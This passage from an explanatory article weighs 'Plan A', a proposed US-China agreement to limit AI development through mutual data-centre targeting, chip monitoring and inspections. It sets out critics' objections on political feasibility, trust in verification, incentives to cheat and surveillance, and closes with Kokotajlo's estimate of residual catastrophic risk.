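Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. Plan A goes much further by having the two sides agree on which data centres each may destroy and when. Its inspectors would also give each government better evidence than satellite photographs for deciding whether to act.

### The case against Plan A

The greatest difficulty may be getting the two governments to agree. According to Astral Codex Ten, China has reasons to accept a deal because it shares some American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. By the same argument, the United States has a reason to refuse, since it is ahead, and President Trump's stated aim in September 2026 was to keep that lead. Kokotajlo responds that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do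 the same. He thinks China's progress depends so much on American discoveries that slowing the United States would also slow China. An American president might not believe this. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians connect AI with China in the way the plan requires, and thought a government that feared superintelligence would take over the companies instead.

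*Introducing Plan A* calls the deal "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side tried to cheat. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disagrees, arguing that each government would still have to trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes and the other side's first declaration of its chips. It would also have to trust that the inspectors were not collecting intelligence for other purposes. The devices still have to be developed. The plan's supporters expect this to take one or two years and cost only a few billion dollars, but by their own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. That work would have to speed up soon for a deal to be possible in 2029.

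One critic argued that fear of AI would not prevent cheating. Two frightened governments would set a lower ceiling, but each could still gain power by secretly going above it. In Gan's model too, each country always does better by cheating if nobody is watching. This is a stronger argument for better monitoring than against a deal, since a moderate chance of discovery can deter a country from cheating if its rival is ready to respond.

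Plan A would let dozens of companies catch up, to prevent a few executives or one government from controlling superintelligence. But two governments would control the supply of advanced chips, and other countries would join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Some critics also fear a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Silicon Valley often claims that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. This reply is fair for rules that cover only large data centres, but weaker for limits on research, because Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations.

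Kokotajlo estimates that the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if both governments carried out the plan. He compares this risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.
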